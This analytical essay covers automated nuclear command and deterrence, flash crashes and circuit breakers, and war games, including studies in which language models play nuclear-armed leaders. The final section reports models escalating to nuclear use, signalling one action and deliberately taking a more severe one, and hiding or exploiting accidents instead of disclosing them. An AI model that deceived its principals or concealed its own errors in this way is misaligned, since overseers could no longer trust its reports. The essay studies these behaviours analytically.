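Schelling saw that a government might gain from having less control. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can credibly raise the risk of a war nobody chooses. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". He compared it to two climbers tied together near a cliff edge. One of them can't plausibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip.

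Pre-delegation can work as such a threat, because an enemy has to fear the local commander as well as the president. A machine could make the threat stronger. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that irrationality wouldn't stop a computer from launching, so a leader who hands over the decision resembles a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

Three experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatens a nuclear response. Some were told that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

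In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of a nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points compared with the explicit threat that Putin controlled. Under the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed defying him, compared with 10.9% under the human threat. People also thought an accidental launch was more likely. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

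The third used 117 members of Parliament, each of whom saw both kinds of threat. They put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39% either way, but were slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a machine was involved, the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates or found backing down easier to justify to voters.

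These effects are modest and inconsistent, and a survey can't reproduce the pressure of a real crisis. The scenario also skipped the hardest step, proving that a government has given up control, by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government can't easily prove this, because its enemy would suspect that a hidden off switch existed, and one probably would. The Soviet Union never tried to use Perimeter this way. It kept the system secret, so Perimeter could insure against a first strike but could not intimidate an enemy.

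Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that leaders will always want the tightest control available. A government might automate part of its force because doing so looks dangerous. China, France, Britain and the United States have committed to limiting AI's role in nuclear command, but nuclear states have no agreed definition of keeping a human in the loop (Kimball 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*).

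### What conventional machines can borrow

Some of these safeguards would suit the frigate's drones with little change. Designers could program the drones to fly home if they lose contact, as SAC's bombers did. A commander's permission to use them could lapse as soon as he can reach a higher headquarters, as under Eisenhower's instructions, or whenever a new government takes office, as with the British letters. Software could block firing unless two different kinds of sensor agree. That check did more than anything else to end the American alarms, and a machine can make it in seconds rather than minutes.

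Other safeguards depend on conditions that conventional war lacks. Having bombers turn back unless they received an order to attack worked because the Soviet Union could not reliably jam them all. Jamming is now routine, so an enemy who knew that the drones went home when they lost contact could clear the strait by jamming them. Coded locks suited a few thousand closely guarded warheads. An army that uses up thousands of drones a week could put a lock on each one, but soldiers under attack would soon share the code or leave the drones unlocked.

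The balance between "always" and "never" also changes when a weapon's failure is unlikely to destroy a country, as Feaver and Geers argue about cyber weapons. Leaders then have less reason to accept the risks of pre-delegation to guarantee a response, but they can also survive more mistakes. A mistaken interception by the frigate would usually be tolerable, which is why navies already automate interception. Feaver and Geers similarly think that attacks on networks may move too fast even for a commander with advance permission, so some automatic response is inevitable, and acceptable as long as it stays defensive. They are much more cautious about automatic counterattacks.

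Of the nuclear safeguards, human doubt carries over least well to automated warfare. Petrov had a few minutes, and he could reason that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. An officer on the frigate might have ten seconds, and if hostile drones arrive every day, as in Hormuz, he has good reason to believe that the next contact is real. Disbelief was usually correct for the nuclear watch officers because they were guarding against an event that had never happened, but it is usually wrong in a war already under way. A person assigned to catch the machine's mistakes in such a war will tend to expect an attack whenever the machine reports one.

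## What happened in the stock market flash crashes, and is war comparable?

Flash wars remain hypothetical, but trading programs react to each other at machine speed every working day, and exchanges record their orders to the millisecond. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5% to 6% in four and a half minutes, leaving them 9% or 10% below their opening levels. Most shares had largely recovered by 3 p.m. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that no news explained such a brief collapse. The crash supports part of the flash war argument, but markets have protections that no battlefield has.

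### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading in the United States, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their staffs' joint report at length. The report begins with the E-mini, a contract traded in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if shares fall.

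Prices had been falling all day, partly because of the debt crisis in Europe, and fewer people than usual were willing to buy. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that press reports widely identified the company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The program was set to sell 9% as many contracts as had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about twenty minutes. According to the joint report, the same company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using several methods that took account of price and time.

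High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold much for long, and by 2:41 they were selling too. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Whoever chose the 9% setting had in effect used volume as a measure of how many people wanted to buy.

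By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic rule then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The rule applies when a run of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price too far because few buyers are waiting. During the pause, traders could enter, change or withdraw orders, but no trade could go through. Trading restarted with an auction, like the one that opens each day. CME Group, which runs the exchange, said in a speech about the crash that the price reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points, or about 4%, in the next three minutes.

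Individual shares kept falling. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening, and these pauses left even fewer buyers. Some sell orders then met only "stub quotes", token offers at absurd prices that dealers had posted because the rules required them to offer something. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several shares, but orders went to other exchanges. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had been at about $40 a few minutes before, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to a CME Group note written four days later. By then the E-mini had been recovering for more than two minutes.

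Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel those trades. An investor who sold at 59% below the 2:40 price had to accept the loss.

### The dispute over causes

The joint report gave the fund's sale a central role in the crash. CME Group (2010), the exchange operator, objected the next day that the fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of trading on the day of the crash, and that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The fund did more than half of its selling while prices were rising again. CME Group had a reputation to protect, but its figures are consistent with the joint report, in which the program sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts before the recovery began.

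The sale could still be to blame despite these figures, because a sale can be a small part of total trading and still be far more than anyone is willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that fast traders and other middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them on 6 May or the three days before.

They also looked at how the fast traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, and found the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. A draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) had said that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both findings can be true, because programs that behave as usual may still worsen a crash when someone sells an unusually large amount.

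Menkveld and Yueshen (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, blame a broken link between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than a fund that holds the same shares, traders buy the E-mini and sell the fund, which brings the E-mini seller buyers from other markets. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same thing on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart. From this evidence, which they call suggestive, they infer that trading between markets had weakened and left the seller with only the buyers in Chicago.

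In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. CFTC (2015) accused him of "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders. His program kept four to six very large sell orders in view, always a few steps away from the current price so that nobody would accept them. On 6 May 2010, it ran for over two hours before the steepest fall, with close to $200 million of apparent selling. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and, according to CFTC (2016), admitted that he had manipulated the E-mini's price on the day of the crash. *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that the judge credited his "extraordinary cooperation" and added only a year of home detention to the four months he had already spent in jail.

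His guilty plea established what he did, but not how much it contributed to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market and found that offers as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and think the fund's sale in a nervous market is enough to explain it. They can't rule out that some trading programs were designed to detect the kind of imbalance he created, because the owners keep their programs secret.

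The role of the five-second pause in the recovery is disputed. CME Group says the pause gave buyers time to return, and the timing fits. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the fall. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those reports as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. Traders may have stayed away because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, and returned when they could tell which were old. The pause may have been necessary for their return but not sufficient.

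These researchers had nearly complete records and years to study them. Five years after the crash, prosecutors charged a man whom the joint report had not mentioned. After a clash between two drone fleets, each government would have only its own records and perhaps a few hours to decide whether the other had attacked deliberately.

### Smaller crashes that nobody could watch

The 2010 crash lasted long enough for people to see it on their screens. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for much shorter ones. They counted every case in which a share's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just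 to notice that his king is in check. Johnson and colleagues also found that the statistical pattern of these events changed at durations below about a second, which they took as a sign that machines were then trading only with each other.

Later work weakens the idea that programs were triggering one another. Tobias Braun and colleagues (2018) found that in at least 60% of the extreme events they studied, a single order caused most of the price change. Someone had tried to sell more than the waiting buyers wanted, so the price fell. Most of these events therefore look more like one weapon firing by mistake than like a flash war. They still show how often fast systems make errors that end before anyone can correct them, and that such errors usually stay small.

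### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost over $460 million in one morning, and no rival's program triggered the loss. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, programmers moved the counter used to stop it, and nobody retested the function.

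In July 2012 Knight installed new software that used Power Peg's old on-switch for a different purpose. A technician forgot to copy the software to one of eight servers, and no second person checked. When the market opened on 1 August, that server took 212 small customer orders and began filling them repeatedly. In about 45 minutes it made four million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

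Knight's staff had many chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed the emails as alarms and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen didn't display limits or keep up with the volume. While looking for the fault, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

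Knight had a human on the loop throughout, and its staff had 45 minutes to respond, whereas a frigate's crew might have only seconds. They had the authority to stop the server but did not know which part of their system was at fault. As with the military plans of 1914, an old instruction was still in place when circumstances changed, but at Knight nobody remembered that it existed.

### How market circuit breakers work

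American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. The version in force during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 didn't stop trading, because a 10% fall no longer triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m. Regulators replaced it in 2013. If the S&P 500 now falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two limits don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. These rules would have halted trading during the Flash Crash, when the S&P 500 was at one point down about 8.6%.

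Single shares have a separate system called Limit Up-Limit Down. It bans trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. If offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on every exchange. Sellers can then no longer take their orders to an exchange that is still open, which was the problem with Accenture's shares.

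The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. The bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Some of the pauses made matters worse. A fund that tracks an index is worth the sum of its shares, and dealers normally keep its price close to that sum. With many of those shares paused, dealers couldn't work out the sum, so they offered less or withdrew. One large S&P 500 fund briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close while the index was down about 5%. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause.

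Something similar happened in currency trading on 7 October 2016, when the pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes. An automatic pause stopped trading in pound futures in Chicago. Dealers elsewhere had been using the futures price as a guide, and an inquiry under the Bank for International Settlements found that losing it made more of them withdraw from the market.

China tried a market-wide circuit breaker for only four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index crossed both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 13 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

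The American breaker fared better in March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 set it off four times.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices ended lower than when trading had stopped. The halts didn't reverse the falls, and there was no reason to expect them to, because investors were reacting to real bad news about the economy. But trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% limit. A pause is much more likely to end a fall caused by a lack of buyers, as in 2010, than one caused by bad news.

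### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a circuit breaker to halt trading soon may sell now, for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough people do this, their selling pushes prices towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), using a mathematical model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile near the limit and so makes a halt more likely.

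The two minutes of trading in China on 7 January are the most striking evidence of a magnet effect, which the Chinese regulator mentioned when it withdrew the circuit breaker. But investors were also frightened that week because the currency was falling and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with the circuit breaker gone, the index still fell about 5%, though it didn't go on to 7%.

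Studies of single shares disagree about whether price limits have a "magnet effect", in which prices move faster as they approach the limit. Cho and colleagues (2003) found the effect near the upper limit in Taiwan, where a share could then move no more than 7% in a day, with weaker evidence near the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain. A Spanish share that reached its limit went into a five-minute auction and then traded again, so a seller who hadn't sold before the limit was reached lost little by waiting. An American industry group that reviewed the halts of March 2020 also found no significant magnet effect, although its members had helped to design the rule for halting trading.

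All such studies are hard to interpret because a market already falling fast may reach the limit whether or not the limit speeds the fall. Still, the cases together suggest that people rush to trade when a halt would shut them out for a long time and when the limit is near. In China, only two percentage points separated the trigger for a short pause from the trigger for closing the market for the day, whereas the gap in the United States is thirteen points.

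### Two episodes in 2025

On 7 April 2025, a false report that President Trump might suspend new tariffs for 90 days spread through social media and news services. American shares gained over $2 trillion in value within minutes, then fell back when the White House denied the report. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading, because it responds only to falls. In 2013, someone caused a brief crash by hacking the Associated Press's Twitter account and reporting explosions at the White House, according to INSEAD Knowledge. In both cases, people restored calm by denying the report, which everyone could then see was false.

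When cryptocurrency prices fell on 10 October 2025, each exchange followed its own rules and nobody had the power to stop trading on all of them. Many cryptocurrency customers trade with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically sell their holdings when prices fall too far. After Trump threatened China with new tariffs, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of these customers' positions within a day, and each forced sale could lower prices further and help trigger more sales.

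### Comparing a market with a war

CME Group could stop the fall in the E-mini because every E-mini trade runs through its computers. It had no side in the trades, and nobody could keep trading without it. Two navies have no shared system that could stop them both in this way. A powerful outside country can sometimes fill that role, as Russia did between Israel and Syria in 2018, but it has to persuade both governments, and it has its own interests.

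Everyone in a market also sees roughly the same price, so they can agree on whether it has fallen 7%. In the strait, the frigate's government might count sunken boats while its neighbour counts dead sailors, and each would hide some of its own losses. If delayed price reports helped drive buyers away in 2010, people who can't agree on what has happened in a war will find it much harder to calm down.

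A falling share price partly corrects itself, because shares eventually become cheap enough to attract buyers who had no part in the panic. Nothing similar happens when a drone destroys a radar. Outsiders may join a war to restore the balance, as Clausewitz noticed, but they take days or months and can just as easily widen the war. A growth factor above one is therefore more worrying between armed forces than between traders.

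Damage from a market crash is also easier to undo than damage from an attack. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades in an evening. Knight could cancel very few of its trades, but investors rescued it with $400 million within days. Nearly eight years after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. Compensation can't bring the passengers back, and a government under attack is unlikely to hold its fire just because compensation may come later.

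Exchanges and traders earn nothing while a market is shut, so both buyers and sellers want it to reopen in good order. Enemies who stop fighting may both want peace, but either may also use the time to rearm. Traders also need their trading partners to survive, since a bankrupt firm can't pay its debts, whereas a government may be trying to ruin its enemy.

Markets do, however, offer some evidence about machines that face hostile opponents. Sarao made his money by deceiving other people's programs, and traders who learn that a rival must sell sometimes sell first to force the price down, then buy back more cheaply. But the police arrested Sarao, whereas a navy would probably reward an officer who deceived an enemy's drones in the same way.

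Most of these differences make war more dangerous than trading, and they make the success of market pauses weak evidence of what a military pause would achieve. Ammunition and distance are exceptions that make war less dangerous, since a frigate can't fire missiles the way a trading program can send thousands of orders a second for almost nothing.

### Which lessons survive

The finding that fast traders' programs behaved on 6 May as they had all week applies to war better than the others, because it doesn't depend on an operator or a shared price. A navy that investigated a clash between drone fleets might likewise find no malfunction in its own drones. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes modern markets as complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear power plant, and Sagan described nuclear forces the same way.

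Precautions can also interact badly. Each trading firm that switched off its programs in 2010 protected itself and left fewer buyers for everyone else. If the frigate's drones flew home whenever their data looked doubtful, the frigate might have to fire earlier at anything that approached. Stopping one part of a connected system can also leave people in another part without information they rely on, as happened during the pauses of 2015 and 2016.

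The magnet effect has a military equivalent. A captain who knows that his weapons will lock for an unknown time after the tenth engagement has a reason to use the ten quickly and on the most valuable targets. This is close to Schelling's premium on haste, except that the captain's own side has created it. The evidence from Spain suggests that a short lock with a reliable end would give him less reason to rush than a long one.

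Knight's failure offers the most practical lessons, because a government can fix the equivalent faults without the enemy's agreement. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its server with those that had come in. Exchanges already run similar checks on every order. Futures Fundamentals' *Market Protections of an Electronic Trade* describes limits on an order's size, the customer's credit and how far the order's price may be from the market's. The exchange rejects any order that breaks one of these limits. The frigate's software could apply a similar rule. If its radar has tracked twelve boats and the drones send a request to attack a thirteenth, the weapons should stop until an officer has looked. A second technician should check each software update, and old functions should be removed from the drones.

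Such a check would have stopped Knight's server within seconds, and a false alarm would have cost the firm almost nothing. But if a false alarm stops a frigate's weapons, a thirteenth boat that its radar had missed may sink the ship.

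## What have war games with machines and AI models shown?

War games come closer to real fighting than markets do. Armies have used them since the early 19th century to practise decisions they can't rehearse any other way. In recent years researchers have added automated weapons to the games, and some have replaced the players with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results of the games with models, which have produced alarming headlines, depend a good deal on the rules.

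### People commanding machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous weapons. The players could choose how much their machines did without human approval, and they used these settings to show the other side how determined they were. The machines' speed then led to escalation that nobody had intended.

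Together, these findings mean that a government that shows resolve by giving its machines more autonomy has fewer people able to stop the next exchange, just as the crisis is getting worse. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. If the frigate turned away from the coast as a gesture, a captain on the other side might understand it, while his drones only tracked the change of course.

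This was one exploratory game, and it used no real drone fleets. The machines in such a game behave as its designers expect them to. Such a game can show how players use fast weapons, but it can't measure how quickly a real clash would escalate.

The American political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reported a more reassuring result in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He put national security professionals through a simulated crisis in which the enemy shot down an aircraft, and varied whether it had a crew. Players who lost a drone responded more mildly than those who lost a crewed aircraft, apparently more from calculation than from emotion. A real case fits his result. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the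 loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Lin-Greenberg's result is compatible with RAND's. His players had time to notice that nobody had died and to decide how much the loss mattered. Forces that automatically return fire skip that decision, unless somebody has programmed them to treat a lost drone as less serious than a lost crew. Mild responses also have a drawback, since RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better.

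CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test from 2023. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, faced a nuclear-armed rival whose moves the designers had fixed in advance. Only one of two groups received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. In the first round, the estimate made no significant difference to how the players responded. Most combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, though both groups worried that the rival's automated warning systems might misread extra reconnaissance flights. With so few players, the test could have detected only a large difference. The players also deliberated at human speed, so the game did not test what happens when AI leaves people no time to react.

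### Early games with language models

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran a war game with no human players. Copies of a language model ran eight invented countries, each choosing every day from a list of actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models this way. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one whose developer had not trained it on human ratings of its answers.

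Unlike most such studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In it, 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and models simulated the same players. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

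### A nuclear crisis between three models

The most widely reported study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with the better nuclear force and the other with the larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

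On each turn, a model assessed the crisis in writing and predicted its opponent's next move. It then signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions, described only in words, that Payne adapted from the American strategist Herman Kahn's ladder of escalation.

After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more aggressive action. A side that got five points ahead won immediately. From the first nuclear threat upwards, each action also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

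| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended games won | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games with a deadline won | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use or a higher step | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Reached a threat against cities or a higher step | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Chose an all-out nuclear attack | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Launched an all-out attack by accident | 0 | 2 | 0 |

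The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves. The next two rows include those games and count both sides of them.

### Threats, tactical use and all-out attack

*Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the announcement from Payne's university, King's College London, states that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats. Tactical use here means a strike on a military target, and a strategic threat means a warning that the enemy's cities will be attacked next, so neither is an attack on cities. Readers of headlines such as Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* could easily miss this distinction.

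The 95% figure may also overstate deliberate nuclear use. Payne's category for tactical use includes every higher step on the ladder, and two of those steps are threats against cities that involve no explosion. A model that jumped straight to such a threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon. He mentions only three occasions when a model threatened cities before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold, so this error may be small. But his counts also include accidents, and an accident could turn the forward deployment of tactical weapons into a strike.

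The rate of nuclear use also depends on whether one counts games or actions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, points out that no model chose tactical nuclear use or anything higher in more than about 11% of its actions. A long game counts towards the 95% even if it includes only one such action.

All-out attacks on cities were rare. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that the models launched three, but the accident rule caused two of them by escalating what GPT-5.2 had chosen, which was a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose an all-out attack, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions said that the enemy was about to strike first and that hesitation meant annihilation.

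Even after these corrections, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in a large share of the games, whereas no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Their written reasoning mostly treated nuclear use as one more way to apply pressure.

### Why no model gave way

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions, though a losing model might reduce its violence. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times.

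Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in. The scoring offers a simpler explanation. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and territory went to whichever side acted more aggressively, so a concession could only lose territory. A model could even win by destroying the enemy's cities, as long as the enemy didn't do the same on that turn.

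The real crisis of 1962 ended with concessions on both sides. The Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Both leaders could count this as a success because they badly wanted to avoid a war. Payne's game gave no points for avoiding one, and judging the frigate's drones by the boats they sink also leaves this out.

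Simulations with a different design have ended differently. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations with AI models in which nuclear use usually stayed limited. Decisive victories were rare, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage.

Payne's results on how the models affected each other depend less on the scoring. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other stepped back only about a quarter of the time. How far a crisis went also depended on the pairing, and as with the two booksellers on Amazon, nobody could have worked this out by studying one side alone. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond hints that it might use nuclear weapons. When it played Claude in the same scenario, the crisis rose to a nuclear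 attack on a military base inside one country's homeland. Between Claude and Gemini, it reached threats against cities.

At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, so opponents learned to believe it. At middle levels, which ran from a nuclear explosion staged as a warning to a tactical strike, 70% of the time it went further than it had announced. Deceiving an enemy is normal in war, but a government trying to end a crisis needs the enemy to believe its promise to stop. If the government has let a model both send the messages and choose the attacks, the enemy may have little reason to believe that promise.

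### Accidents that nobody explained

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. In the prompts, Payne invited the models to tell the other side when an escalation had been unintended, but none did. In their private reasoning, some models treated the accident as an advantage, because it made them look reckless or gave cover for a deliberate escalation they were about to choose.

Their opponents took the accidents for deliberate acts. When Claude had an accident in one game, GPT-5.2 attributed the unexpected escalation to Claude's habit of escalating. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances, as Iran's leaders may have done after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655.

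The models had some reason to assume that an opponent's actions were deliberate. Even at the worst setting, at least 85% of nuclear-level actions went as the model had chosen, so "deliberate" was usually the right guess. An opponent also had no independent sensor or neutral party to help it check a claim that something had been an accident. The game suggests that a model told to win may not disclose its own side's mistakes. A government that let a model handle messages in a crisis would want a separate rule that every accident is reported directly to a person, who can then decide whether to call the other side.

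The LessWrong critique also objects that accidents in the game could only make things worse. Real accidents can instead make an attack weaker than its commander intended, for example when an order gets lost or a missile fails to leave its tube. The accident rule therefore pushed every nuclear crisis toward escalation, whatever the models chose.

### What a deadline did

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every time it faced another model. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and its highest action was typically between threatening cities and giving a final warning before destroying them. In one game, the winner would take a whole mining concession on turn 15, and GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative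 is certain strategic defeat". It chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

Claude's average level of aggression hardly changed between open-ended games and games with deadlines, but it beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with deadlines. In one of the losses, Claude was about one point from outright victory on the second-last turn and assessed GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. The approaching deadline had changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, which made its past behaviour a less reliable guide than usual.

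The sample is small, with four open-ended games and eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would still fall in the deadline games by chance about 3 times in 100. A more serious problem is that the two sets of games differed in more than their deadlines. The open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and rising powers. Those with deadlines included one in which the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and another in which defeat meant execution or prison for the leaders. The text of the second included the words "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those stakes as much as to the deadlines. Payne acknowledges this problem. He also reports that in earlier rounds GPT-5.2 held back in the nuclear-attack scenario when nothing enforced its deadline. That suggests the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those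 rounds.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, separated the two. In each period of his much simpler game, two models chose either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best result for a player was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game could last up to ten periods, but only some of the models were told this. He ran 80 games of each kind with four models.

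| What changed | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Two players who could also send messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there were ten periods | 100% |

Textbook game theory predicts the result in the last row. In the final period there is no future cooperation to protect, so each player does best to attack. Each can foresee this, which removes the reason to hold back in the ninth period, then in the eighth, and so on to the start. The models set out this argument in their written reasoning. The first and last rows differed only in what the players knew about when the game would end, so in this game knowing the deadline caused the difference in results. The game left out nearly everything else that matters in a crisis, including any way to make concessions.

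### The same model with different instructions

Later studies have changed the game instead of repeating Payne's. GPT-5.2 appears in two of them, with nearly opposite results.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for advice on the last move of a board game. The player they advised had nuclear weapons and the opponent had none. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians or ethics. Working in English, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear strike in every run, 30 each with its side losing, level and about to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended one in 90% of runs when its side was losing and in none otherwise.

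Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, again including GPT-5.2, to advise real countries in crises. The exercise had no score and no instruction to win. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

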